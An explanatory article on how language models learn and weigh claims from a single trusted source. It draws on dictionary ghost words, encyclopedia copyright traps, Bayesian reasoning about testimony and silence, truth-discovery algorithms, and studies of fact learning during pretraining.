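# How language models weigh a lone claim from a highly trusted source

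## What a lone claim is and where a model meets it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their facts from published text. That text includes *lone claims*, which are statements that one source makes and no independent source repeats or denies. A *trusted source* is one with a strong record or reputation for accuracy, such as a major encyclopedia, a scientific journal or a government agency. Lone claims from trusted sources are the hardest to handle because there is good reason to believe them but nothing to check them against.

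The 1975 New Columbia Encyclopedia has an entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel (1942–1973), an American photographer invented by the editors as a copyright trap. According to the entry, Mountweazel came from Bangs, Ohio, started out designing fountains, became known for pictures of New York buses, Paris cemeteries and rural mailboxes, and died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. No independent work records this life, so a rival encyclopedia with an article on Mountweazel could only have copied it.

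Dictionaries contain such traps too. From 2001 the New Oxford American Dictionary listed *esquivalience*, "the willful avoidance of one's official responsibilities". The entry, quoted in *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005), dates the word to the late 19th century and suggests a French root. In 2005 news leaked that the dictionary contained an invented word beginning with *e*. Curzan (2014), in *Dictionaries and the idea of "real words"*, recounts that the writer Henry Alford identified it among the 3,128 entries under that letter after consulting six lexicographers, and that the editor-in-chief, Erin McKean, confirmed his finding. In an email that the lexicographer Paikeday (2005) passed on to a linguistics mailing list in *"esquivalience" is out*, McKean named her colleague Christine Lindberg as the inventor and agreed to delete the entry.

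Webster's New International Dictionary printed the word *dord*, meaning density, by mistake in 1934. Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* traces the entry to a paper slip from July 1931, on which a chemistry consultant had written "D or d" as an abbreviation for density. The dictionary's staff normally put spaces between the letters of a headword, so whoever handled the slip read it as a single word, and another editor added a pronunciation. The entry had no etymology, and the publisher's files held no example of anyone using the word. An editor caught the mistake in 1939, but the entry did not disappear until 1947.

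The coelacanth is a good reason not to assume that a statement found nowhere else is probably false. In March 1939, *A living fish of Mesozoic type* (Smith, 1939), a two-page letter in *Nature*, announced that a fish from a group thought extinct for some 65 million years had turned up off South Africa. The evidence was thin. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library, Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer came upon the fish on 22 December 1938, could not reach the ichthyologist J. L. B. Smith, and had to have it stuffed and the organs thrown away. Science News' *Find "extinct" fish alive in South African waters* also covered the discovery, but it relied on the same stuffed fish and so added no independent evidence. The next specimen came in December 1952. For almost fourteen years, the claim that the coelacanth had survived was true but had about as much independent attestation as *dord*.

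### Prediction, weights and context

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of those steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To answer a question the model picks a likely next word, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

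The probabilities come from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this works. The model is a network of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a *weight*. When the model predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in *post-training*, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

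Whatever the model keeps of the Mountweazel entry after pretraining is a small shift in weights that it also uses for every other photographer, not a separate record. That shift can still be detectable, at least for text designed to leave one. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers adapted the mapmakers' and lexicographers' trick to AI by inserting purpose-built sequences into documents, then testing whether a model had trained on them.

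A trained model can also encounter a claim through *retrieval*. Many AI systems search the web or a database when they receive a question and place the documents they find in the *context*, the text the model reads as it answers. The model then has the claim's wording, often with a web address or a publisher's name. Without retrieval, it has to answer from its weights and may have retained the statement but not where it came from.

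Neither route shows the model that a claim is alone. Nothing in the encyclopedia entry indicates that no other work mentions the photographer. Whether a claim is alone depends on all the other documents, so a model would have to infer it from what was missing from its training data or search results. A search that returns five pages shows very little about the rest of the web.

### Absorb, flag or average away

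Imagine a model trained on everything in print in 1938. Somebody asks it whether physicists have another word for density. It could answer in three ways:

- "Yes, physicists also call it dord."
- "Webster's dictionary of 1934 gives 'dord', but no other source seems to use it."
- "No, physicists simply call it density."

A model that gives the top answer has *absorbed* the claim, treating it as fact without mentioning its source. A model that gives the middle answer has *flagged* the claim, reporting it with a note that it rests on one source. Declining to rely on the claim also counts as flagging. A model that gives the last answer has *averaged away* the claim. It has assigned *dord* a probability based only on its frequency, and gives the more common statement instead.

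A model that averages away lone claims gets *dord* right. But if asked in April 1939 whether any coelacanths are alive, it would answer "No, they died out with the dinosaurs", while a model that absorbs Smith's letter would answer correctly. Flagging the claim would have informed the reader properly both times, which is roughly the aim of newsroom rules on single sources. However, a model that flagged everything it had found only once would hedge about a great many true things.

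Whether a model repeats a lone claim can depend on the direction of the question. Suppose 10,000 passages in the corpus give the physicists' term for density, and one of them gives *dord*. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would answer *dord* once in 10,000 times when asked for the term. If asked what *dord* means, the same model would answer "density" with near certainty, because the only passage containing the word gives that meaning.

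Real models do not match their corpora perfectly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also give a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that have no pattern to learn. After pretraining, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect made-up answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The argument builds on a statistical method that uses the number of things seen once to estimate how much was never seen. A model can get never-seen facts right only by luck, so the bound does not imply that the once-stated birthdays are the ones it gets wrong.

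Models usually fill the gap with something plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that a model is more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer that concept is in the pretraining data. So even when no competing statement exists, a guess that resembles more common facts can displace a claim.

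### How often an encyclopedia outruns its sources

A reference work can also become the only visible source for a claim when its own citations do not support that claim. This is much more common than an invented photographer, which is rare. Researchers have measured it for Wikipedia, which matters more than most references because it reaches models through both pretraining and retrieval.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, used the language model GPT-4o-mini to split the sentences of 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies into small factual claims. This produced nearly 50,000 claims from the opening sections, or leads, and about 100,000 from the article bodies. Wikipedia's guidelines expect the body to support the lead and cited sources to support the body, so the researchers checked lead claims against the body and body claims against the cited sources. For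 each claim, GPT-4o-mini selected up to three sentences of the best evidence and scored the support from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). The researchers counted claims scoring zero or less as unsupported.

By that standard, 19.3% of lead claims had no support in the body of the same article, and 26.5% of body claims had no support in the sources they cited. The body sentences behind 82% of lead claims had no citations, so those claims could not be traced to an outside source.

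These numbers have limitations. The study used only sources that anyone can open online, so it could count a well-founded claim as unsupported if the claim rested on a printed biography or a paywalled article. It covered only people, and other subjects may differ. The scoring also depends on judgment. In a pilot on 160 claims, human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they did among themselves. However, the researchers suspect that sentences that should have a citation but don't would do worse than the ones they checked.

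An unsupported claim can still be true, and it isn't a lone claim if other sources make it too. For example, leads often stated dates and places of birth and death that the body never repeated, but for a famous person these will be in many other books. The study does show that a person or retrieval system following Wikipedia's own links would find no support for roughly a quarter of the cited body claims, and would have only Wikipedia's word for them.

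### Four situations that look alike

People use "only one source says so" for several different predicaments, and a model that handles one of them well may handle another badly.

Before the leak, *esquivalience* was a clear example of a lone claim. One dictionary defined the word, and nobody disputed it because nobody else had reason to mention it. A model has no disagreement to detect in such a case, so it can rely only on the source's reputation, the claim's plausibility and its absence from other sources.

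Smith's letter, by contrast, reports a living coelacanth, which contradicts what a model whose training text ended in 1938 would have stored, that the whole group died out long ago. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*, here between a document and the model's stored information. It will arise whenever a trusted source reports something new, because the weights stop changing when training stops. The model has to determine whether the document is mistaken or its stored information is out of date.

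The term also covers disagreement between documents, which happens even inside a single trusted work. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the encyclopedia for contradicting facts. The system flagged 44 possible contradictions, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate is probably higher, since the system may have missed some. In one of their examples, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates its creation to 1492, the year he was born. A claim that another independent document contradicts is no longer a lone claim, though it may still have only one source supporting it. If a model retrieves only the faulty table,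 the conflict won't appear in its context.

Some lone claims look corroborated because people have copied them. By August 2005 *esquivalience* had appeared on Dictionary.com, and Gruber (2005) found the full entry, including its fake etymology, in the Dictionary application on Apple computers, which used the Oxford text. Someone counting sources would have found three, all leading back to Lindberg. Smithsonian magazine's *Being in the Dictionary Doesn't Always Mean Something's a Word* reports that *dord* also kept resurfacing for years in the work of careless compilers. Word Ways' *Ghost Words* quotes a 1904 account of an older ghost word, *abacot*, a mangled form of *bycocket*. It passed from Henry Spelman's glossary through the dictionaries of Bailey, Ash and Todd, each repeating the last without checking. The invented disease bixonimania is a recent example.

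This is probably the hardest of the four for a language model. In training, every copy is another *exposure*, an occasion on which the model learns from a text stating the same thing, and the training objective does not discount copies. Human readers are not much better protected. In the email agreeing to delete *esquivalience*, McKean noted that people now seemed to be using the word and that the dictionary might have to put it back in a few years.

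## How much belief a lone claim deserves

Before asking whether a model believes lone claims too readily, we need to know how far a careful reader would believe them. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is:

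odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a report if its claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing the same report if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the report is equally likely either way and should not change how strongly anyone believes the claim.

Suppose a meteorite fell in a county of 100 parishes, each equally likely. A geological survey that names the right parish 98% of the time reports that it fell in Ashby. Before the report, the odds on Ashby were 1 to 99. If the meteorite fell in Ashby, the probability of this report was 0.98. If it fell elsewhere, the probability was 0.02 ÷ 99, assuming the survey's mistakes are spread evenly over the 99 wrong parishes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.02 ÷ 99), or 4,851. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives odds of 49 to 1, a probability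 of 98%.

The answer equals the survey's accuracy because two effects cancel. The 99 alternatives made Ashby unlikely at the outset, but they also made it unlikely that a mistaken survey would name Ashby. This is why it's reasonable to believe an encyclopedia about an obscure painter's date of birth, even though thousands of other dates were possible.

### Unlikely claims and likely errors

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the rule for any source. Let r be the probability that the source is right, and let ν(v | y) be the probability that its answer is v, given that the truth is y and the source has made a mistake. The probability of a report of v is r if v is true and (1 − r) × ν(v | y) if y is true. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the amount by which a rational reader should shift toward v and away from y:

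shift in log-odds = log(r / (1 − r)) − log ν(v | y)

The shift is the log-odds of the source's reliability minus the logarithm of ν, the probability of that particular error. Because ν is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so subtracting it increases the shift. For the meteorite, the survey's reliability contributes 3.9 and the rarity of the error contributes 4.6, for a total of 8.5, the natural logarithm of 4,851. The language models that Kawada and Kellis tested depart from this rule by giving too little weight to their prior beliefs.

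A single trust score for each source is enough only if the source's errors are spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. Suppose the survey's software fills in the county town whenever a clerk leaves the location blank, so that half of all mistakes name the county town. A report naming the county town then has a likelihood ratio of only 49 × 2 = 98, and the posterior is about 50%, even though the survey is still 98% accurate overall. *Dord* was a case of this kind. Misread slips are a known way for nonexistent words to get into dictionaries, so a strange headword with no etymology deserves less belief than the dictionary's overall record would suggest.

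The cancellation also fails when a claim is unlikely but the corresponding error is not. For example, a source might correctly answer 98% of yes-or-no questions about events with a prior probability of one in a million. Each question has only one wrong answer, so any mistake about an event that didn't happen is a report that it did. The likelihood ratio is 49, and the source's report raises the event's probability to only about 1 in 20,000.

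The philosopher David Hume reached much the same conclusion in the eighteenth century in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. In terms of Bayes' rule, a report makes an event more likely than not only if, beforehand, a false report was less probable than the event happening and being truthfully reported. A witness's good reputation makes a report more believable, but it may not be enough when the event is very improbable. Hume cites a Roman proverb about refusing to believe a story even if Cato told it.

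Hume also discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and says the prince "reasoned justly", although the accounts were true. In a footnote he distinguishes events that go against experience from events that merely lie outside it. The inhabitants of Sumatra had always seen water flow, but they had never seen water in Russia in winter, so they couldn't be sure what it would do there. Smith's coelacanth was closer to frost than to a miracle. Although nobody had recorded a living one, most of the sea was still unsearched.

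The hard part in practice is knowing how often a source would make this sort of report falsely. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* defines a source's reliability for a report as 1 − q/p, where p is the probability that the source reports the claim when it is true and q is the probability that it reports the claim when it is false. A source that never makes false reports of this kind has a reliability of 1, however many truths it misses. So gaps in an encyclopedia are no reason to doubt what it includes. An encyclopedia that is 98% accurate overall may also print false reports of living fossils far less often than 2% of the time, because its editors check such claims more carefully than they check birthdays.

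### What the silence of other sources is worth

Now suppose that, besides the survey's report, the reader has the diaries that five people in Ashby kept that week, and none mentions a meteorite. If each person would independently have recorded a fall in the parish with probability 0.3, the chance that all five would miss a real one is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the meteorite fell elsewhere, they had nothing to record, so the chance that none would mention it is 1. The reader should therefore multiply the odds by 0.17, which lowers them from 49 to 1 down to about 8 to 1 and the posterior from 98% to about 89%.

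If the diarists were keener, and each had a 0.8 probability of recording the fall, the chance that all five would leave it out is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The posterior drops to about 1.5%, even though the survey is as good as before and the number of silent diaries is the same.

| Evidence | Odds on Ashby | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's report alone | 49 to 1 | 98% |
| Plus five silences, chance of mention 0.3 each | about 8 to 1 | about 89% |
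| Plus five silences, chance of mention 0.8 each | about 1 to 64 | about 1.5% |

These figures assume that if the claim were false, the other sources would have had nothing to mention. That's reasonable for the survival of a fish or the existence of a photographer, so Lillian Mountweazel's absence from other books was evidence against her existence. The assumption doesn't hold for a date of birth. A person has a birth date whether or not the claimed one is right, so a biography that omits it is equally likely either way, and the claim stays at 98%.

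The figures also hold only if the diarists kept silent independently of one another. If all five were away at the same fair, their silences together are no stronger evidence than one. With a 0.8 chance of mention, one silence lowers the odds from 49:1 to about 10:1, so the posterior is 91% instead of 1.5%.

Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes an analysis by the philosopher Timothy McGrew that could explain a number like 0.3. It breaks the chance of finding a mention of an event into three probabilities: that an author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it after noticing, and that the record would have survived and become known. The chance of finding a mention is roughly their product. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, the product is about 0.3 and silence raises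 that probability to less than 0.6, so even a fairly diligent author's silence can be weak evidence.

Milstead applies the method to a Victorian argument about Papias, a second-century bishop. Walter Cassels argued that Papias did not know the gospels of Luke and John as we have them, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. The evidence could have been lost at six points, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If it had a 0.6 probability of surviving each one, Eusebius's silence would raise the belief that Papias did not know these gospels from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

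Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has studied the everyday version of this reasoning, including in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an Illinois Times column, Goldberg tells of a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, saying he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but news outlets had given it little attention. The same reasoning works well for a collapse of the Eiffel Tower, because everyone would hear about it.

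*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out the five conditions in Goldberg's account. Some source must exist that reports on such matters, it must reliably uncover and publish them, and it must have had enough time to do so. The person must not have come across a report of the claim, and must be in a position where they would have if there had been one. The paper's example of failure is a white worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that the police treat Black drivers unjustly and dismisses the claim because he thinks the newspapers would have reported it. The claim is true, but prejudice has kept it out of the papers he relies on, and reading more papers that leave out the same stories would not help him.

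Where these conditions do hold, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, as Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) argue in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. Archaeologists rely on this. Wallach (2019) reports in *Inference from absence* that excavators in Israel's Araba valley found large numbers of camel bones only from the late tenth century BCE onward, and dated the arrival of domesticated camels to that time. They had also found one fragment in an older layer, but they didn't let it change the date, because if people had kept camels earlier, there should have been many bones.

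Most lone claims in reference works are ones that few other sources would have reason to repeat. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives the example of a video arguing that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini happened around 2500 BCE, rather than between 1627 and 1600 BCE. The lack of news about a change in expert opinion gives a layperson no grounds to dismiss the video, because news outlets don't follow such things. The same goes for a small correction to an estimate of how much the climate will warm. Counting the silent sources is therefore not enough, because silence should count heavily against a claim that many others would have had reason to repeat, but hardly at all against a detail in a specialist entry.

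### Agreement and copying

The opposite error is to count a repeated claim as independent confirmation. Suppose two villagers, each right only 60% of the time, both say that the meteorite fell in Ashby. One villager's claim alone would justify a belief of 60%. If they reached their answers separately, the two claims together justify 99.6%, more than the survey's report does, because two villagers who were both wrong would rarely name the same parish out of 100. But if one villager repeated what the other said, the justified belief stays at 60%.

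Bovens and Hartmann count sources as independent if each source's report depends only on the fact it reports. Once we know whether that fact is true, the other sources' reports should not help us predict this one. Witnesses fail this test if they confer, or if they all saw one thing and inferred the rest. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, three witnesses to a murder all saw only a butler's jacket. Their reports of the jacket, a kitchen knife and the butler's affair with the victim's wife look like a convincing case to anyone who doesn't know this.

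By this test, a well-constructed encyclopedia entry does not corroborate itself. The details of Mountweazel's career fit together, but one set of editors made them all up. According to Bovens and Hartmann, confidence in a body of reports depends on how expected the content was, how reliable the sources are, and how well the reports fit together. The third factor doesn't apply to a lone claim, because it has no independent report to fit with.

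Alexandra (2014) illustrates the point about copying with a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on expertise. Bob accepts a claim from Andrew because he takes Andrew to be an expert, then repeats it to Charles, who has already heard it from Andrew. Goldman calls Bob a "non-discriminating reflector" and holds that Bob gives Charles no further reason to believe the claim. Under Kawada and Kellis's formula, too, a rational reader should entirely discount a perfectly correlated second report. Partial copying is harder to assess, because Bob's repetition does give Charles some further reason to believe the claim if Bob would have objected to an obvious mistake.

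### Estimating sources and claims together

All of this assumes that the source's accuracy is known. Computer scientists have built *truth-discovery* algorithms for cases where it isn't. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes these algorithms as combining conflicting information from many sources while estimating how reliable each source is. The reasoning is circular, because the algorithms judge a source by whether its claims are true, and judge those claims by the reliability of the sources making them. They therefore start with a guess and repeat both estimates until the numbers settle.

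TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2008, is an early example. According to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), it assumes that a claim is wrong only if every source making it is wrong. If two sources each have a trust score of 0.8, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their shared claim gets a confidence of 0.96. Each source's trust then becomes the average confidence of its claims.

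Google's researchers built a larger system of this kind, which Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, ran on 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. One of their examples concerns Barack Obama's nationality. Four web pages give it as American and two as Kenyan. The example starts every page at an accuracy of 0.6 and allows for ten possible wrong answers. A round then goes as follows:

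1. Each page gets a vote equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ln(10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4), which is about 2.7.
2. The votes for each answer add up to 10.8 for American and 5.4 for Kenyan. An answer that no page gives has 0.
3. Converting the votes back into probabilities gives 99.5% for American and 0.4% for Kenyan.
4. Each page's new accuracy is the average probability of all the facts it states. A page with the Kenyan answer and nine other facts rated at 90% would get (0.004 + 9 × 0.9) ÷ 10, or 0.81.

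The next round uses the new accuracies, so the pages no longer have equal votes.

When only one page makes a claim, the claim's probability equals the page's current accuracy, just as the meteorite report came out at 98%. Averaging that probability back into the page's accuracy changes nothing. A page that makes only lone claims therefore keeps its starting accuracy, because the algorithm can revise a page's accuracy only from claims that other sources also address. Dong and colleagues sometimes left sources out of their tests if their accuracy had never moved from its starting value.

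Sources with few claims are a related problem, because one or two facts are too few to judge a source's accuracy well. In Dong and colleagues' data, 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts. The researchers merged small pages with others from the same website, so that an obscure page is judged by the whole site's record. Readers do something similar when they trust an unfamiliar encyclopedia entry because the other entries have held up. Setting the starting accuracies using Freebase, a database of accepted facts, also improved the results, though Freebase supplied much of the answer key for grading them.

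A website's popularity can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

In this method, a page that gives no answer has no vote, so the silence of other pages never counts against a lone claim. The system does weigh silence when it judges whether its extraction software has read a page correctly. If a program that finds 99% of the facts on a page does not find a particular fact, that counts as 4.6 votes against the fact being there. If the program finds only half the facts, it counts as 0.7 votes against. This is an argument from silence that uses measured coverage, and coverage is hard to measure for all the writers who might have mentioned a photographer.

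The method also assumes that sources are independent, so it can greatly overestimate a claim's probability when sites copy one another. Suppose three sites carry the entry for *esquivalience*, each with a starting accuracy of 0.8, and again allow ten wrong answers. One site alone would give the entry a probability of 80%. Three give it 99.98%, and in the next step the algorithm raises the accuracy of all three because they agree. Dong and colleagues noted that some websites scrape their data from others, and that detecting this across billions of sources was still an open problem. TruthFinder uses a damping factor to compensate for dependent sources, but this also reduces the weight of agreement between independent ones.

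## Whether a model learns a fact stated in one document

Unlike a truth-discovery algorithm, pretraining does not keep a score for each source. How much of a lone claim the model retains depends mostly on how often the claim appears in the training data and in what wording.

### One sentence in training

In each training step, the model predicts a batch of text and the algorithm adjusts the weights once. For OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, a batch holds roughly 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

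In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took saved copies of OLMo-7B from partway through its training and continued training them on the usual text. They added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to some batches. Each passage appeared either once, ten times verbatim, or ten times in different words, with 100 steps between exposures. At every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the key phrase in each of 1,800 test sentences. Some of these sentences copied text from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of the passage's statements.

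The probability jumped soon after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. The jump was largest for the exact wording and smallest for the combined statements. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating these small gains, and that it starts giving the fact as an answer only when the gains have made it more probable than the alternatives.

The losses follow a simple rule. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the last peak, the share of the gain that disappears between them is:

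share lost ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as it does between steps 100 and 1,000. For exact wording, halfway through the range of checkpoints, the constant *a* was 0.25 after verbatim repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases. If the logarithm is base 10, 0.25 means that the model loses about a quarter of the gain with every tenfold increase in steps. Verbatim repeats gave a bigger initial boost, but the model forgot them faster, and the two conditions were at a similar level by step 2,000.

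If the line continues downward, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues call the interval at which this happens the *learnability threshold*. Gains from a fact that recurs less often than this never accumulate, however long training lasts. Suppose the threshold for some fact were 10,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the fact would need about 40 evenly spaced appearances, and the model would not learn it from a sentence it saw once.

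The threshold is an extrapolation, and Chang and colleagues expect it to vary between kinds of fact. It also depends on how developers train the model. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but they estimated that the effect would disappear completely dozens of times sooner.

### How many exposures an answer takes

A model can assign a fact a higher probability and still answer a question about it incorrectly. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured answers directly, using four-option questions. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks, and trained models with 360 million weights from scratch while controlling how often each fact appeared. The facts appeared in short, varied documents resembling blog posts,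 advertisements and forum replies.

With no exposures, the models scored around chance. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. That is a lot of repetition for a multiple-choice question, which only requires recognising the right answer.

These models were small, and they were trained on each fact at short intervals. Their training run was about 7.2 billion tokens, so 300 exposures meant one about every 15 steps. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 300 mentions would be more than a hundred times further apart, leaving much more time for the model to forget the fact between mentions. But a larger model probably learns more from each mention.

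A test on real facts in a real corpus gave a figure of a similar order of magnitude. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. For English, the cut-off that best separated facts the model knew from facts it didn't was 108 documents. It classified 82% of facts correctly, and the model recalled only seven of the English facts below it. A document can mention both France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital of France, so the number of documents that state the fact may be smaller.

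Models can still learn rare facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia alone, after labelling every mention of a person, place or thing in it. This let them look up which training steps included a passage that mentioned both the subject of a fact and the answer. Among facts with only one to ten such passages in a stretch of training, the largest model learned 8%. It also forgot 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000 such passages.

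The 8% may be too high, because Gottesman and colleagues counted a fact as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it, and a model can sometimes guess a person's country or religion from their name. Timing also seems to matter, not just frequency, since the model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. A lone claim that appears late in training has less time to be forgotten.

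### What larger models change

Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters learned more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion. Training the same model for longer didn't help in this way, since a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from each exposure than one trained on 170 billion. The researchers suspect that larger corpora help mainly by repeating more facts often enough for the model to learn them.

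Two studies of smaller models disagree about which facts larger size helps with. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, increasing size from 170 million to 1 billion weights helped with facts that had at least 100 shared passages but did little for rarer ones. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 172 to 432 million weights on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of each fact. The larger models did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, but size made no consistent difference above that.

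Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability that a model knows a fact after x mentions:

probability correct = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that the model gets more from each mention. For their two Llama-type models, α was 0.103 and 0.120, which gives:

| Mentions in training text | 208 million weights | 360 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 18% | 19% |
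| 10 | 31% | 34% |
| 100 | 45% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 62% |

The 12% score at zero mentions includes educated guesses, as well as facts whose mentions the counting method missed. The curve also understates performance on common facts, where both models scored above 85%. By these figures, one mention adds six or seven percentage points, and a larger model increases that gain only slightly.

Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Christoph and colleagues checked which of several given statements the model assigned the highest probability, so even a weak trace of the fact could change the result. Gottesman and colleagues required the model to produce the answer itself. If so, increasing a model's size may help it retain a weak trace of a rare fact before it helps the model state the fact without being given options.

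The largest model in any of these experiments has 7 billion weights, and today's leading models are far bigger. The trend in Chang and colleagues' results suggests that these bigger models need fewer exposures, but we can't reliably infer an exact number from the curves.

### Repeating a sentence and restating a fact

A model gains different abilities from ten copies of a sentence than from ten different statements of the same fact, even though both count as ten exposures. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the models on either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

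The researchers then asked whether, for example, a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader accepted only the right conclusion, and a lenient one also accepted an answer that just stated the fact. After verbatim repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones, so the model could often recite the fact but not use it. After varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. The gap was similar at both model sizes, and repeating the fixed statement more times did not close it.

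The difference grew when the researchers taught the model twenty facts in a row. After training on repeated statements, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% after training on varied examples. The wording of the later facts caused this difference. The model remembered an early fact about equally well however it had learned it, as long as it learned the later facts from varied examples.

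For facts that the model had learned from repeated statements and then failed every question about, a median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to a lone claim than it did before training and still be unable to answer a question about it.

These percentages come from fine-tuning, with many updates devoted to one fact at a time, so they won't carry over to pretraining. But the difference between repeating a claim and rewording it still matters for lone claims. A model will probably be much better at reasoning with a discovery that fifty journalists describe in their own words than with a dictionary entry that fifty websites copy word for word, even though it sees each one fifty times.

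### What facts seen once reveal about errors

Kalai and colleagues treat facts stated once statistically, deriving a lower bound on errors without assuming anything about how weights change. The bound is based on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three obscure painters. We can estimate the chance that an eleventh statement, from the same kind of text, will be about somebody new by hiding each of the ten in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do when the hidden statement is about Einstein or Curie, but not when it is about one of the painters. The estimate is therefore three out of ten, or 30%, because we divide by the number of statements rather than the number of people.

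A *base model* has been through pretraining only. If it is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, about 30% of the birthdays it produces should belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess those dates, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so almost 30% of its birthday statements will be false.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for questions and answers. If s is the share of training statements whose fact occurs once and N is the number of training statements, then with at least 99% probability:

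error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each birthday, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With ten statements, the third term is so much larger than the others that the bound is useless. With 100 million statements and s at 30%, the model's error rate must be at least 28% minus δ.

The once-seen facts need not be the ones that the model gets wrong. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), describes an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data and mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate. It would give all three painters' birthdays correctly and still have an error rate close to the bound. The exposure experiments provide evidence that models also lose the once-seen facts, which suggests that real base models should usually do worse than the bound.

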